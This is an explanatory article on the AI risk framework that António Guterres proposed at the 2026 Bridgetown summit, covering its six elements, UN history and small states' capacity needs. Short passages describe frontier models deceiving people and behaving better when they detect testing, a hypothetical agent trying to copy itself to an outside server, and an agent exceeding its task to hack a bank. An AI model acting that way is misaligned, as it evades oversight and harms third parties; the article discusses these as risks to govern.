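# The multilateral AI risk framework that António Guterres proposed at the Bridgetown summit

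## The Bridgetown summit and the UN's earlier work on AI

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked the UN's 193 member states to develop a common framework within a year for managing the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). He made the request at a one-day meeting on AI safety in Bridgetown, the capital of Barbados. The framework would consist of shared safety measures, testing methods and transparency rules, backed by independent oversight. Grenada Chronicle's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera report, quotes him as asking for a "globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework". No government has adopted the proposal, and participants at the meeting did not negotiate a text.

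### The summit

The UN and Barbados, an island state of fewer than 300,000 people, co-hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety. The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, shared the platform with Guterres. The local outlet Nation News reported the plans on 31 October, a little over three weeks before the summit, in *Barbados to host international AI safety summit* (2026). Participants could attend in person or online.

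Three days before the meeting, the UN expected about 150 participants. Its preview, published by Global Issues as *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), listed ministers from Norway and Finland, AI industry leaders, members of the UN's scientific panel on AI, and the heads of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. The United States was to send a senior diplomat, and the organisers also expected Chinese experts. Turnout seems to have been higher than expected. *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (Tan, 2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, put it at more than 250 representatives of governments, technology companies, AI safety bodies, universities and civil society. Neither figure separates in-person from online participants, so the two may not be comparable.

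Guterres and Mottley held a public conversation during the day. French President Emmanuel Macron and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, spoke by video, according to *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a UN news report carried by allAfrica. According to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*, the Finnish minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which the leaders of Finland and Norway had launched in September.

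The summit opened discussion of the framework and devoted a second roundtable to access, inclusion and linguistic diversity, because developing countries fear missing out on AI's benefits. The hosts kept military uses of AI off the agenda, but Guterres brought up weapons anyway and called the idea of a machine choosing whom to kill "absolutely unacceptable".

The hosts also planned for the summit to produce calls to action and pledges rather than a text that governments negotiate line by line and then accept. The summit issued a statement, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Avoiding negotiations made it feasible to hold the summit at short notice. But attending committed governments to nothing, so a list of those present is weak evidence of which ones support the framework.

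### Frontier models and the countries that build none

Much of the concern behind the summit was about frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. A model that is at the frontier on release drops out of the category as stronger ones appear, often within months, but people go on using it and it keeps whatever dangerous abilities it had. Any rule for frontier models therefore needs a way to repeatedly update which models it covers. The term was already in diplomatic use at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The UK Government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) presented that meeting as the start of a global process to identify, evaluate and mitigate the risks of frontier AI.

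New abilities tend to appear in frontier models first, and sometimes surprise their developers. Guterres said in Bridgetown that AI systems were behaving in ways "even their developers did not always anticipate". Johnson reported in *From AI to ‘killer robots’* that Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, gave a more specific warning in July. Bengio said tests had shown that frontier models can deceive people and can tell when someone is testing them. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it does in use. This is a problem for any evaluator, especially a government with few experts of its own.

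Most governments are in that position. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, told reporters before the summit that developers may build the models in only a couple of places, but the risk can travel anywhere. Someone with access to a model on a server abroad can use it to attack a computer system in a country that has no AI industry. In Bridgetown, Mottley was asked about such a case, in which an AI agent (a program that pursues a goal by taking actions on its own) hacks a bank in Barbados.

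Ordinary use carries risks too. A ministry or hospital that buys a foreign model relies largely on tests that others ran, perhaps in other languages. Guterres pointed to a brief that the scientific panel had released the day before the summit, on the value of countries testing AI systems in their own languages. Models still perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. A safety test in English may miss failures that speakers of those languages would encounter right away.

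Gill cited the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* as evidence of the gap in capacity. High-income countries have 500 incident response teams, which deal with events such as cybersecurity breaches, while low-income countries have six. The World Bank classes over three times as many countries as high-income than as low-income, but the gap per country is still more than twentyfold, and most low-income countries must have no team at all. According to Tan, Mottley concluded that a country that cannot understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its own people.

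### What a Secretary-General can do

Guterres can put a proposal before governments and argue for it, but he can do little more by himself. The UN Charter, the founding treaty of 1945, makes the Secretary-General the organisation's chief administrative officer. He runs the staff, reports every year to the General Assembly, where each member state has one vote, and carries out the tasks that the Assembly and the Security Council give him. Article 99 also lets him bring to the Security Council any matter that he thinks may threaten international peace and security. By long practice, he convenes meetings, appoints advisers and makes proposals of his own. He has no vote in either body, cannot make law or order a state to do anything, and has no authority over companies.

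In Bridgetown, Guterres was using his power to convene and propose. The next day he took the request to the Security Council during an open debate on conflict resolution and technological change. He asked for common baselines for frontier AI systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The speech brought the framework to a more powerful audience, but it remained a proposal.

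Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, about five weeks into the one-year period he set, and his successor will hold the office for the rest of it. The member states had not yet selected a successor when he spoke in Barbados. He said he would advise that person that controlling AI properly was necessary for "humanity to maintain control of our world", but the successor is free to ignore the advice.

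### Treaties, resolutions and declarations

If governments take up the request, they will have to choose a form for the result, and that choice will determine how binding it is.

A treaty is legally binding only on the states that consent to it, usually by signing and then ratifying it. Negotiating and ratifying a treaty takes time. The General Assembly began the process that led to the UN Convention against Cybercrime in December 2019 and adopted the text in December 2024, but the convention could not enter into force until forty states had ratified it.

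A General Assembly resolution is quicker. Member states adopt it by vote or by consensus, but it is a recommendation, so governments need not follow it. Within the UN, however, the Assembly can use a resolution to create a body, define its task and give it a budget. In August 2025, member states used one to create a scientific panel and a regular forum for governments on AI.

Governments can make voluntary declarations without any UN procedure. They sign a statement of intent, sometimes alongside companies, and face no legal consequence if they fail to act on it. The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi produced one in February 2026. Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reported that 86 countries signed it, including the United States and China. The declaration listed voluntary, non-binding initiatives and made no concrete commitment to regulate, and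 critics called it too generic to protect the public. So many countries probably signed because it committed them to very little.

The Security Council is the only UN body that can bind all member states without their agreement, and it can do so only in matters of peace and security. Any of its five permanent members can veto a decision. Two of them are the United States and China, which Al Jazeera's report from Bridgetown calls the superpowers of AI. The UN therefore cannot impose a binding obligation on either country unless that country accepts it or at least declines to block it.

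Gill told reporters on 20 November that countries could use the framework to build their own national AI safety infrastructure. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," he said. In the same Security Council speech, however, Guterres repeated his call for urgent negotiations on a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons. The lighter form is therefore a choice specific to this proposal, and presumably reflects a judgement about what governments would accept within a year.

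### The UN's steps from 2017 to 2026

Guterres first raised AI at the opening of the General Assembly's annual debate in 2017, the year he took office. He praised its potential and warned of its effects on jobs, global security and "the very fabric of societies". Guterres (2026) recalled in *AI panel races against time* that only two other world leaders used the term that year.

In October 2023, Guterres set up a High-Level Advisory Body on AI. He could do this on his own authority because the body only gave advice. NE Herald's *At UK's AI Summit, Antonio Guterres says risks outweigh rewards* reported that its members came from government, business, the technical community, civil society and academia, and that he wanted their recommendations to feed into a planned agreement on digital technology.

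Member states adopted that agreement, the Global Digital Compact, by resolution in September 2024. JURIST's *UN secretary general discusses future of AI accountability* describes it as a UN framework on digital cooperation and the governance of AI. As a resolution, the compact is not legally binding, but it gave the UN a mandate to build institutions for AI.

The August 2025 resolution used the mandate to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which gives all governments the same evidence to work from, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where they discuss how to respond. In remarks the UN published from the Dialogue's launch that September, Guterres promised that "every country will have a seat at the table of AI". He said the Dialogue would complement the work of smaller groups such as the G7 and the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries.

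The General Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members in February 2026. Guterres announced the appointment at the New Delhi summit (United Nations in India, *India AI Impact Summit*), and the Panel held its first meeting online soon afterwards. On 1 July, Guterres presented the Panel's preliminary report in New York with the co-chairs, Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026).

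The first Global Dialogue followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reported that governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups took part, and that the Panel told them safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's capabilities. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never joined a discussion on AI before. GDN Online noted that the organisers did not intend the meeting to produce a treaty.

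Parts of the Bridgetown proposal had circulated before the summit. In January, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) suggested that the Dialogue work towards a common testing and evaluation framework for frontier models. Guterres made a similar case in Geneva, saying that when countries agree on how to test systems, measure risk and assign responsibility, "safety travels with the ...", while a patchwork of incompatible rules raises costs and protects no one. In November he added a deadline and a direct request to member states.

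Guterres had reason to think leaders were listening. By Gill's count, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026, up from three in 2017 (Guterres and two others, by his own recollection). Gill said the Bridgetown summit was meant to build on that momentum. The count measures attention to AI rather than support for common testing or outside oversight, since a leader could be counted for fearing the loss of jobs to AI or for fearing the loss of access to it. Governments' next scheduled opportunity to discuss testing and oversight together at the UN is the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, about halfway through the year that Guterres gave them.

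## What Guterres asked member states to build

### Two versions of the request

At the press conference that closed the Bridgetown summit, Guterres called on member states to "begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", according to the UN report that allAfrica carried. *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), an AFP story in the Express Tribune, quotes a stronger request he made in Bridgetown, for member states to "coordinate efforts" and "develop within the next year" a framework backed by independent and credible oversight.

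The stronger sentence probably comes from his opening speech. AFP describes him as addressing the conference, and Tan's account of his remarks to the summit has the same phrase about oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) draws on the press conference and also mentions the deadline, so he may have repeated it to reporters.

A government could satisfy the first version by sending a diplomat to a meeting. The second calls for a finished framework by late November 2027, and anyone could check whether states had met that deadline. The two are compatible, because states cannot develop a framework without discussing it. But a reluctant government could easily deflect the deadline by quoting the Secretary-General's own words and pointing out that discussions have begun. The UN had announced beforehand that the summit would open discussion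 on the proposal, so the deadline was the new part. When Guterres spoke to the Security Council the next day, he talked of working toward a framework and, in Xinhua's account, gave no date.

In neither version did he say who should draft a text or how states would approve it.

### The wording, part by part

"Globally inclusive" means that every member state could take part, including those with no AI industry. Guterres told the summit that countries exposed to the technology should have a voice in decisions about it, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). Having a voice does not give a country a veto, and he did not say how states would make decisions. If all 193 must agree, any one of them can block the text. If a majority is enough, states could adopt a framework that the United States or China rejects, which would leave out many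 of the models it is meant to cover. He also left open whether AI companies would join the talks. They know more than most governments about how to test their models, but they would be helping to write the standards for their own products.

A "principles-based" text sets out aims and leaves the method to whoever applies it. "Developers should test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it" is a principle. A detailed rule would name the abilities, the tests and the result that would block a release. Principles go out of date more slowly than detailed rules, since a test that is hard for models one year can be too easy the next. Governments also find it easier to agree on principles, partly because it is easier to claim to have followed them.

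Guterres did not list the principles he had in mind, but his earlier speeches suggest some. In September he asked for guardrails to make AI "safe, transparent and accountable", with human dignity at the centre, according to Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres’s agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026). In a keynote before the first Global Dialogue, summarised in dig.watch's *Keynote-António Guterres*, he spoke of preserving human agency, oversight and accountability. Few governments would object to these principles, and most could claim to respect them without changing much.

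"Multilateral" means that many governments would make the agreement together. A deal between Washington and Beijing would not qualify, nor would a code that companies adopt among themselves, such as the voluntary code that a group of American technology executives accepted in September at a meeting with President Donald Trump. A multilateral agreement can be either a treaty or a non-binding declaration.

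"Risk management", a term from fields such as engineering and finance, means identifying what could go wrong, estimating how likely and how serious it would be, reducing the danger and continuing to check. It assumes that the activity will continue and that some risk will remain, so a state that joined the framework would not be agreeing to a ban or a pause. Guterres told reporters that the purpose was "not to stop innovation or spread fear". He did not say how much risk is acceptable or who should decide. Those questions are hard to settle when one country earns most of the profit from a model and another suffers the damage.

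The US National Institute of Standards and Technology used a similar name in January 2023 for its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations. The agency does not use it to inspect or penalise anyone. If governments modelled their framework on it, they could produce something useful within a year, but it would not include oversight.

Oversight is the most demanding part of the request. "Independent" presumably means independent of the developers, but it could also mean independent of governments, some of which fund AI companies or buy from them. An independent body may still not be credible, for instance if it lacks skilled staff or access to the models, or if one of the two leading AI powers thinks it serves the other.

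Guterres may have wanted something fairly modest. According to AFP, he suggested that countries could start by agreeing on shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for independent oversight. Agreeing on requirements is a much smaller step than creating a global overseer. States could decide, for example, that whoever checks a developer must have access to its models and not take instructions from it. Each country could then appoint its own body to do the checking.

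### The six elements

At the closing press conference, Guterres called for "a common foundation for AI safety", which the UN's report breaks down into six elements. The report gives no detail on any of them, so readers have to infer what each would mean in practice.

Shared safety measures would be precautions that every developer of an advanced model takes. They might include protecting the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft and preparing a way to shut off a model that turns out to be dangerous. Large developers already take such precautions under policies that they write and can change themselves. Under the framework, a company would work from a list that it did not control, and a government would expect the same precautions from foreign and domestic suppliers. In Bridgetown, Mottley endorsed one candidate for the list. Asked whether her government should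 have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, she said yes and added that it had to be "a condition of the sale".

Common approaches to testing would make results comparable. Two institutes can test the same model's ability to break into computer systems and reach opposite conclusions if one lets the model use software tools and try a hundred times while the other allows a single attempt without tools. If institutes agreed on the conditions and on the terms for reporting results, a company could run one set of tests for many markets. A small state could rely on another country's results and focus its own work on what those tests leave out, such as performance in local languages. But institutes that run identical tests would miss the same problems, so states would have reason to keep some variety.

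The third element, "clear safeguards and standards", concerns what happens after a test. A safeguard is a protection, such as a filter that blocks requests for help in making a weapon, and a standard sets the level of protection a company has to reach. Guterres connected testing to safeguards in his Security Council speech, where he asked for common methods to evaluate and verify risks and for "the safeguards those risks demand". That suggests that the more dangerous the abilities evaluators find in a model, the stronger the protections its developer would have to add before release. A government would need people able to judge whether the protections work. The boundary between this element and shared safety measures is unclear, and negotiators might well merge them.

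Basic transparency would require a company to disclose, for example, which tests it ran, what it found and what the model does badly. A health ministry choosing a model for its hospitals could read this before signing a contract. Some test results would also help attackers or competitors, so a workable scheme would probably have a public summary and a fuller confidential version. Guterres did not say who should receive the information.

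The fifth element, "independent evaluation and oversight of advanced AI models", combines two tasks. In an independent evaluation, people who neither built the model nor answer to its developer test it at one moment. Oversight continues as the company updates the model, connects it to new tools or loosens a safeguard because customers disliked it. The company would have to give outside evaluators access before release, ideally including a version without the usual safeguards, so that they could see what the model can do if someone bypasses them. Oversight would also require the company to keep answering questions and let someone check the answers. A government would have to set up a body for this work, give an existing one more power, or accept another country's findings. Any of these would be a larger change than the other elements require.

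The last element is support to help every country put the rest into practice. Wealthier states, and perhaps companies, would help pay for staff, training and computing power in other countries. Guterres has separately proposed a $3 billion fund for AI capacity in developing countries. With such help, a state could test a foreign system in its own schools or courts before adopting it. Support was not among the starting points that AFP reported. If governments agree on testing and oversight first and leave support for later, countries without testers will be unable to use the framework.

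### Serious incidents and near misses

Guterres also asked for greater openness about serious incidents and near misses. According to Xinhua, he reasoned that countries could then learn from one another and would not have to face the same dangers alone.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to tidy a database, the agent tries to copy itself to an outside server, and a network control happens to block it. No one suffers a loss, so no one outside the company hears of it. Another company that uses the same model without that control could later have the same problem. Near misses are valuable because they are more common than disasters and show how a disaster might begin. Under a reporting scheme, the first company would describe the event to a national body, which would remove confidential details and pass on the lesson. The shared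 terminology that Guterres asked for would help, because countries cannot count or compare incidents they define differently.

Companies have good reasons not to report incidents. A report can become evidence in a lawsuit, damage a share price, or help an attacker if it describes a weakness before it is fixed. Most reporting schemes therefore need to promise confidentiality or protection from punishment. Guterres proposed neither, and he did not say how serious an incident would have to be before companies reported it or who would receive the reports.

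Someone would also have to establish what caused an incident. In Bridgetown, Guterres cited recent technological outages and cyberattacks as proof that digital systems are vulnerable, and said AI was amplifying the threats. The Associated Press reported that month, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, that the US government and the companies concerned saw no evidence that a series of outages in mid-November was linked or caused by attackers. The outages show how much depends on digital systems, but they are weak evidence about AI. A body that investigated such events and published its findings could settle such questions.

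### Whether Gill's description leaves room for oversight of companies

Gill said that the proposal was neither a treaty nor regulation. He seems to have meant that it would offer practical help to governments that want to set up their own AI safety work. In the same briefing, Global Issues reported, he noted that many countries cannot test models from elsewhere or prepare for incidents such as cybersecurity breaches. On this description, the framework would work like a shared manual that each government adapts.

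Most of the six elements fit that description well, since a manual can explain how to test a model or report an incident. Oversight of companies fits badly, because a manual cannot make a developer open its models to inspectors. This mismatch grew the day after the summit, when Guterres told the Security Council that accountability must reach the companies that build AI systems. "Power on this scale cannot go unaccountable," he said, and he asked for the standard that already applies to the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear technology, who answer to regulators with legal powers.

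The two positions can be reconciled if states agree on a non-binding framework and each then passes binding rules for the companies it can regulate. Guterres has not said this explicitly, but it is the most natural way to read him and Gill together. The weakness of this approach is that frontier developers work in very few countries. If the United States did not legislate, companies there would face outside checks only where they volunteered or where a state law or foreign customer required them.

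Customers have some power over suppliers. Macron argued in his video message to the summit that companies should have to agree to the principles of the Paris Call, the AI safety pledge France had launched earlier in November, before they could sell in a market. Mottley's condition of sale rests on the same idea. A market the size of the European Union could probably get suppliers to accept such a condition, but Barbados alone could not, since a supplier that disliked the terms would lose little by leaving. Conditions of sale also don't affect models whose weights anyone can download for free.

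### How the proposal developed

The main ideas are older than the Bridgetown summit. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the advisory body that Guterres had set up the year before, listed functions that international institutions should perform. These included developing and harmonising standards, safety and risk management frameworks; monitoring risks, reporting incidents and coordinating emergency responses; and compliance and accountability based on norms. The six elements of the Bridgetown request include counterparts to all of these except emergency response. A state hit by a fast-moving AI incident would thus have shared lessons from earlier cases but no agreed place to call for help.

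Guterres's own version began with the technical part. In February 2026 he argued for common technical baselines, meaning shared minimum expectations for how developers build and test AI systems. In Geneva that July, he asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). Eleven days later, at a conference in Shanghai, he called for common approaches to testing, risk assessment and responsibility (Guterres, 2026, *Technology that will shape the future of humanity*). He offered the Chinese audience much the same package he had offered the UN's members, and he praised the Global AI Governance Initiative that President Xi Jinping launched in 2023.

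Guterres made a more political argument when he spoke to reporters on 16 September. CNA's *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* (2026) noted that more and more AI companies were calling for slower development at the time. He named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and deepening inequality. But he did not endorse a pause by only those who were willing, saying that voluntary pauses would fail if only a few countries took part. AsiaOne's *UN chief urges global AI co-operation* (2026) reports that he appealed directly to the competitors in AI to cooperate, and warned that the world could not afford "a race to the bottom on AI safety".

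Guterres presumably reasoned that a country that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals. It also has little way of knowing whether others that promised to pause have done so. Common baselines would partly solve the first problem, because developers could no longer gain time by skipping precautions that their competitors take. Outside checks would partly solve the second. The framework would supply some of what a coordinated slowdown needs, although Guterres did not ask for a slowdown in Bridgetown.

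Guterres's Security Council speech of 24 November went further than the previous day's list on verification and the accountability of companies. Evaluating a risk means measuring what a model can do, while verifying it means confirming that a claim about the risk is true, such as a developer's report that its model cannot help make a biological weapon. Guterres spoke of verifying risks, which is narrower than verifying that states or companies keep their promises. Only the latter would show a government that its rivals were also following the framework. He told the Council that the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue were the means for building this cooperation, but he did not explicitly assign the work to anyone.

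### What remains undefined

Besides the principles, Guterres also left open which models the framework would cover. He referred to "advanced AI models", "powerful AI systems" and "frontier AI systems", but defined none of these terms. One option is a threshold based on the computing power used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Such a threshold is easy to check, but it can miss a smaller model with a dangerous specialized ability. Drafters could instead define coverage by measured abilities, which is closer to the real concern, but then someone has to test a model before knowing whether the framework applies to it.

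Two groups of models would be hard to cover under either definition. Companies use some of their strongest models internally for months before release, or never release them, so rules that apply at the point of sale would not cover that use. The second group is military AI systems, which share much of their technology with civilian ones. The summit's agenda excluded military uses, yet Guterres told the Security Council a day later that the line between civilian and military technology was blurring. He has not said whether the framework would cover military systems.

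It is equally uncertain who would do the evaluations. National AI safety institutes have staff and experience, but each answers to its own government, and most countries have none. A new UN body would give every state a share in oversight, but it would have to compete for scarce experts with the companies it was checking, and developers might refuse to hand over their most valuable property. Private auditors could start soonest, but few people would call them independent if the developers chose and paid them. States could also combine these options, for example by having national institutes run the tests while an international body checked that they followed the agreed methods.

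Guterres did not say what should follow if a model failed a test or a company refused to take one. Possible consequences range from publishing the result to banning the model's release or sale. He told reporters in Bridgetown that the evolution of AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety". Taken literally, this would mean holding a model back until evaluators were ready for it, but none of the six elements gives anyone the authority to do that.

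He also did not say who would pay for oversight. The $3 billion fund is for building capacity in developing countries, and he has named no budget for testing frontier models. The source of the money matters because an evaluator that depends on yearly contributions from one or two governments or companies has a reason not to upset them.

### Whether a principles-based text would be too weak

A reporter at the closing press conference described the framework as one that "doesn't exist yet and that is not binding", and asked both leaders whether small states needed enforceable rules on AI. Verum Signal's *UN Secretary-General Guterres Press Conference* (2026), a partial transcript with fact-checks, records the question. In his answer, Guterres turned to COP31, the UN climate conference that had collapsed in Turkey the day before. He blamed the fossil fuel industry for pressing governments not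 to assume their responsibilities.

The comparison supports arguments both for and against starting with weaker commitments. If an industry can stop governments from agreeing on strong commitments, it makes sense to start with weaker ones that companies have less reason to fight. But companies can also press governments later, when they turn the principles into national law, and a government that gives in will not have broken any obligation. Mottley took a firmer position than her co-host, warning that only governments willing to regulate and legislate could rein in the concentration of power in AI.

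The UN's main argument for flexibility is that no single model of AI governance fits every country, and Tan reports that Guterres made this point at the summit. A country that is home to a frontier developer needs inspectors who can examine work inside the company, while one that only buys AI needs people who can test a product in its own languages and institutions, and may not need a licensing office. A detailed global code would probably suit neither country.

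The reporter asked about enforcement, however, and this answers a complaint about uniformity. States can bind themselves to a result and still choose their own means. Under the 2015 Paris climate agreement, each party must legally submit a national plan but decides what the plan contains. An AI framework could similarly require every state with a frontier developer to have an independent evaluator, and leave the evaluator's design to national law. The Paris agreement also shows the limit of this method, because governments can meet their duty with weak plans.

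The case for national variety is also stronger for some risks than for others. Local standards are reasonable for a medical chatbot, because its safety depends on the language its patients speak and the clinics around them. But a model that can help a criminal break into a bank can do so wherever the criminal lives. If minimum standards for that kind of risk varied by country, everyone would be exposed to the weakest one. Guterres's repeated calls for common baselines suggest that he agrees.

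## The Bridgetown Call to Action and what smaller states asked for

Common minimum standards would protect a small country only if somebody there could apply them. Much of what participants asked for in Bridgetown was the money, computing power and trained people needed to do so.

### Who issued the Call and what it asks for

According to Xinhua, the Bridgetown Call to Action urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, roughly the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean. News agency reports summarize the Call but do not give its full text. Xinhua attributes it to the summit as a whole and names no signatories. Governments did not negotiate the text, so it does not bind them, and ministers who attended can still reject any part of it.

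Guterres also described his request for a framework as "a call from Bridgetown", which makes it easy to confuse with the Bridgetown Call to Action. He addressed his request to member states, while the Call to Action is also addressed to organisations that could pay for capacity, and a foundation could act on it without waiting for any government.

Xinhua reports further requests from participants separately from the Call. They wanted stronger public bodies for handling AI risks, above all in the Global South. They also proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run AI models. According to Mottley, participants urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, presumably the one that Norway and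 Finland had started.

According to allAfrica, Mottley said yes when asked whether a frontier AI lab should be financially liable if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados. That is her own position, and the other participants may not share it.

Mottley complained that small states often get no chance to give their views on "the rules that affect them". Guterres's advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries were party to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN, which supports her complaint. A seat in the negotiations would only partly solve this, because a country that cannot test a model has to rely on others to tell it what a good test looks like. More broadly, Mottley wants every country to be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms.

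### Local testing and shared computing power

According to Tan, Guterres told the summit that countries needed more capacity to check whether AI systems work safely in local conditions. For example, if a hospital in Haiti were considering a chatbot that sorts patients by urgency, nurses could write a few hundred questions in Haitian Creole, worded as patients would ask them, and grade the answers. Translating an English test would be quicker but would miss local expressions for symptoms. The hospital would also have to repeat the test after deployment, since an unannounced update from the supplier may change the model's answers.

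This kind of testing needs data, and it needs speakers of the language and people who know the work far more than chips. Developers can use recordings and texts in a local language to improve a model, but evaluators need a separate set of questions to check it. They have to keep those questions private, or a developer might train on them and get a good score that means little. Some philanthropic money already goes to data for improving models. Jamaica Gleaner's *Bill Gates pushes for ‘smart use’ of AI* (2026) reports that the Gates Foundation is building more representative language data.

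A regional GPU pool would be a data centre, or rented time in one, that several governments share. A public institute could use it to run a downloadable model, test it at length and adapt it to a local language without sending patients' records to a company overseas. The pool would help less with testing the strongest commercial models, because those run on their developers' machines and evaluators mainly need the developers' permission. A basic level of computing power would also not be enough to train a frontier model.

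Sharing also creates practical problems. The members have to choose a host country and then depend on its laws, power supply and internet cables. In the Caribbean, they also have to plan for hurricanes. They need a rule for dividing time on the machines. And AI chips go out of date within a few years, so a single set of donated chips won't sustain the service for long.

Small states already share institutions that few of them could afford alone. The Eastern Caribbean Central Bank, for example, issues a common currency for eight island economies. An AI testing body could work similarly, and regional action has some political support. In July 2026 the Caribbean Telecommunications Union, based in Trinidad, stressed that the region needs a structured framework for AI, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Caribbean charts united course for artificial intelligence* (2026). Mottley had made a similar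 appeal to the Caribbean Community (CARICOM), the regional bloc, at a party rally. Nation News' *PM: Need for regional AI policy* reports that she said AI could undermine democracy.

### What the count of response teams measures

The UN's main figure for the capacity gap, which Gill cited, is that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. That is nearly six per high-income country and about one for every four low-income countries.

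The count shows how many teams exist but doesn't measure their size or skill. A rich country may have separate teams for its government, banks and power companies, but one national team of fifty people could be more capable than several teams of three. The total also depends on what the researchers counted as a team. Better data could change the ratio a lot, but it probably couldn't close a gap this wide.

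A bigger limitation is that these teams deal with cybersecurity. They would be relevant if an AI agent hacked a bank, but a country with an excellent team could still have nobody who can judge whether a chatbot gives safe medical advice. The only evidence on that kind of capacity is Gill's more general statement, reported by Global Issues, that many countries lack the means to test models from elsewhere.

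The comparison also omits middle-income countries, where most of the world's people live, and it groups Barbados with the better-off countries. The World Bank classes Barbados as high-income and none of its CARICOM partners as low-income. Barbados's main difficulty is its small size. A country of fewer than 300,000 people can be fairly prosperous and still have only a handful of residents who could evaluate a frontier model. If donors allocate help by national income, they will miss countries like Barbados.

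### The Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building

Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building to narrow the gap. The idea goes back to *Governing AI for Humanity*, his advisory body's 2024 report, which recommended a fund that would accept money and in-kind contributions from public and private sources. The fund would pay for shared computing power, testing tools and datasets, among other things. The Global Digital Compact then asked the Secretary-General for options for financing AI capacity through voluntary contributions.

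His target for the fund is $3 billion. The UN still described the fund as a proposal when the summit met, and Xinhua's account of the Call to Action mentions neither the fund nor a sum.

If the fund divided $3 billion equally among some 130 developing countries, each would get about $23 million. A server with eight high-end AI chips costs very roughly half a million dollars, so a country that spent its whole share on hardware could buy fewer than fifty servers, with nothing left for electricity or staff. The largest developers use hundreds of thousands of chips. The same money could employ thirty evaluators at $75,000 a year for ten years. A fund of this size could therefore make a real difference to testing but would barely affect who can build advanced models.

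If a technology company contributes in kind by donating computing time on its own cloud service, the recipients may build their systems around that service and become paying customers later. They may also hesitate to publish bad test results about a donor's model. An independent board could reduce this reluctance by pooling the contributions and awarding grants without consulting the donors.

### An AI agent in a Barbadian bank

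The question to Mottley about a hacked bank shows what the framework would have to do. Suppose a software company in Canada rents an AI agent from a lab in California and tells it to look for weaknesses in the company's payment software, which connects to a bank in Bridgetown. The agent finds a flaw in the connection, uses it to enter the bank's network, copies customer records and starts transfers to show that the flaw is real. Nobody told the agent to attack the bank, and the bank has never bought anything from the lab.

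Most of the framework's six elements would apply before the event. Under shared safety measures, the lab would limit which outside systems an agent can reach and watch for agents that go beyond their task. Common tests would include exercises in which an agent has the chance to break into a system that its instructions don't mention. A standard would set the highest rate of such break-ins at which the lab could release the model, and independent evaluators would check the lab's figures. Transparency rules would let the Canadian company read the results before giving the agent access to live software. Support would help Barbados's financial regulator learn what to ask local banks, such as whether they have fixed known flaws.

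The framework would help much less during the attack. The bank's staff would see strange transfers, probably without knowing that an AI agent was making them or which company ran it. They could disconnect their own network, but to stop the agent they would need to identify the lab and reach someone there who could shut it down, possibly in the middle of the night. The lab might notice first if shared safety measures required it to monitor its agents, and an incident response team that had received outside support could advise the bank. But testing, standards and evaluation can't do much once an attack has begun, and none of the six elements provides an emergency contact.

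Afterwards, investigators would want the agent's logs, which record each step it took. The lab and its Canadian customer would hold these, and a Barbadian regulator has no power over either. An oversight body could demand the logs if states gave it that authority. Evaluators could turn the incident into a new test, and a common standard would help a court decide whether the lab had been careful. If transparency rules covered incidents, other banks that use the same software would get a warning. Financial support might pay for a forensic specialist, but none of these measures would return the bank's money.

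### Who would pay, and in which court

Mottley would make the lab pay, which makes sense because the lab knows more than anyone else about how its agent behaves, earns money from it and can buy insurance. Having to cover the damage would also give the lab a reason to prevent the next attack. But the Canadian company chose the task and gave the agent access, and the bank may have ignored a flaw it knew about. The lab could compensate the bank first and then recover a share from anyone else at fault. The six elements do not mention compensation, so who pays would depend on national law.

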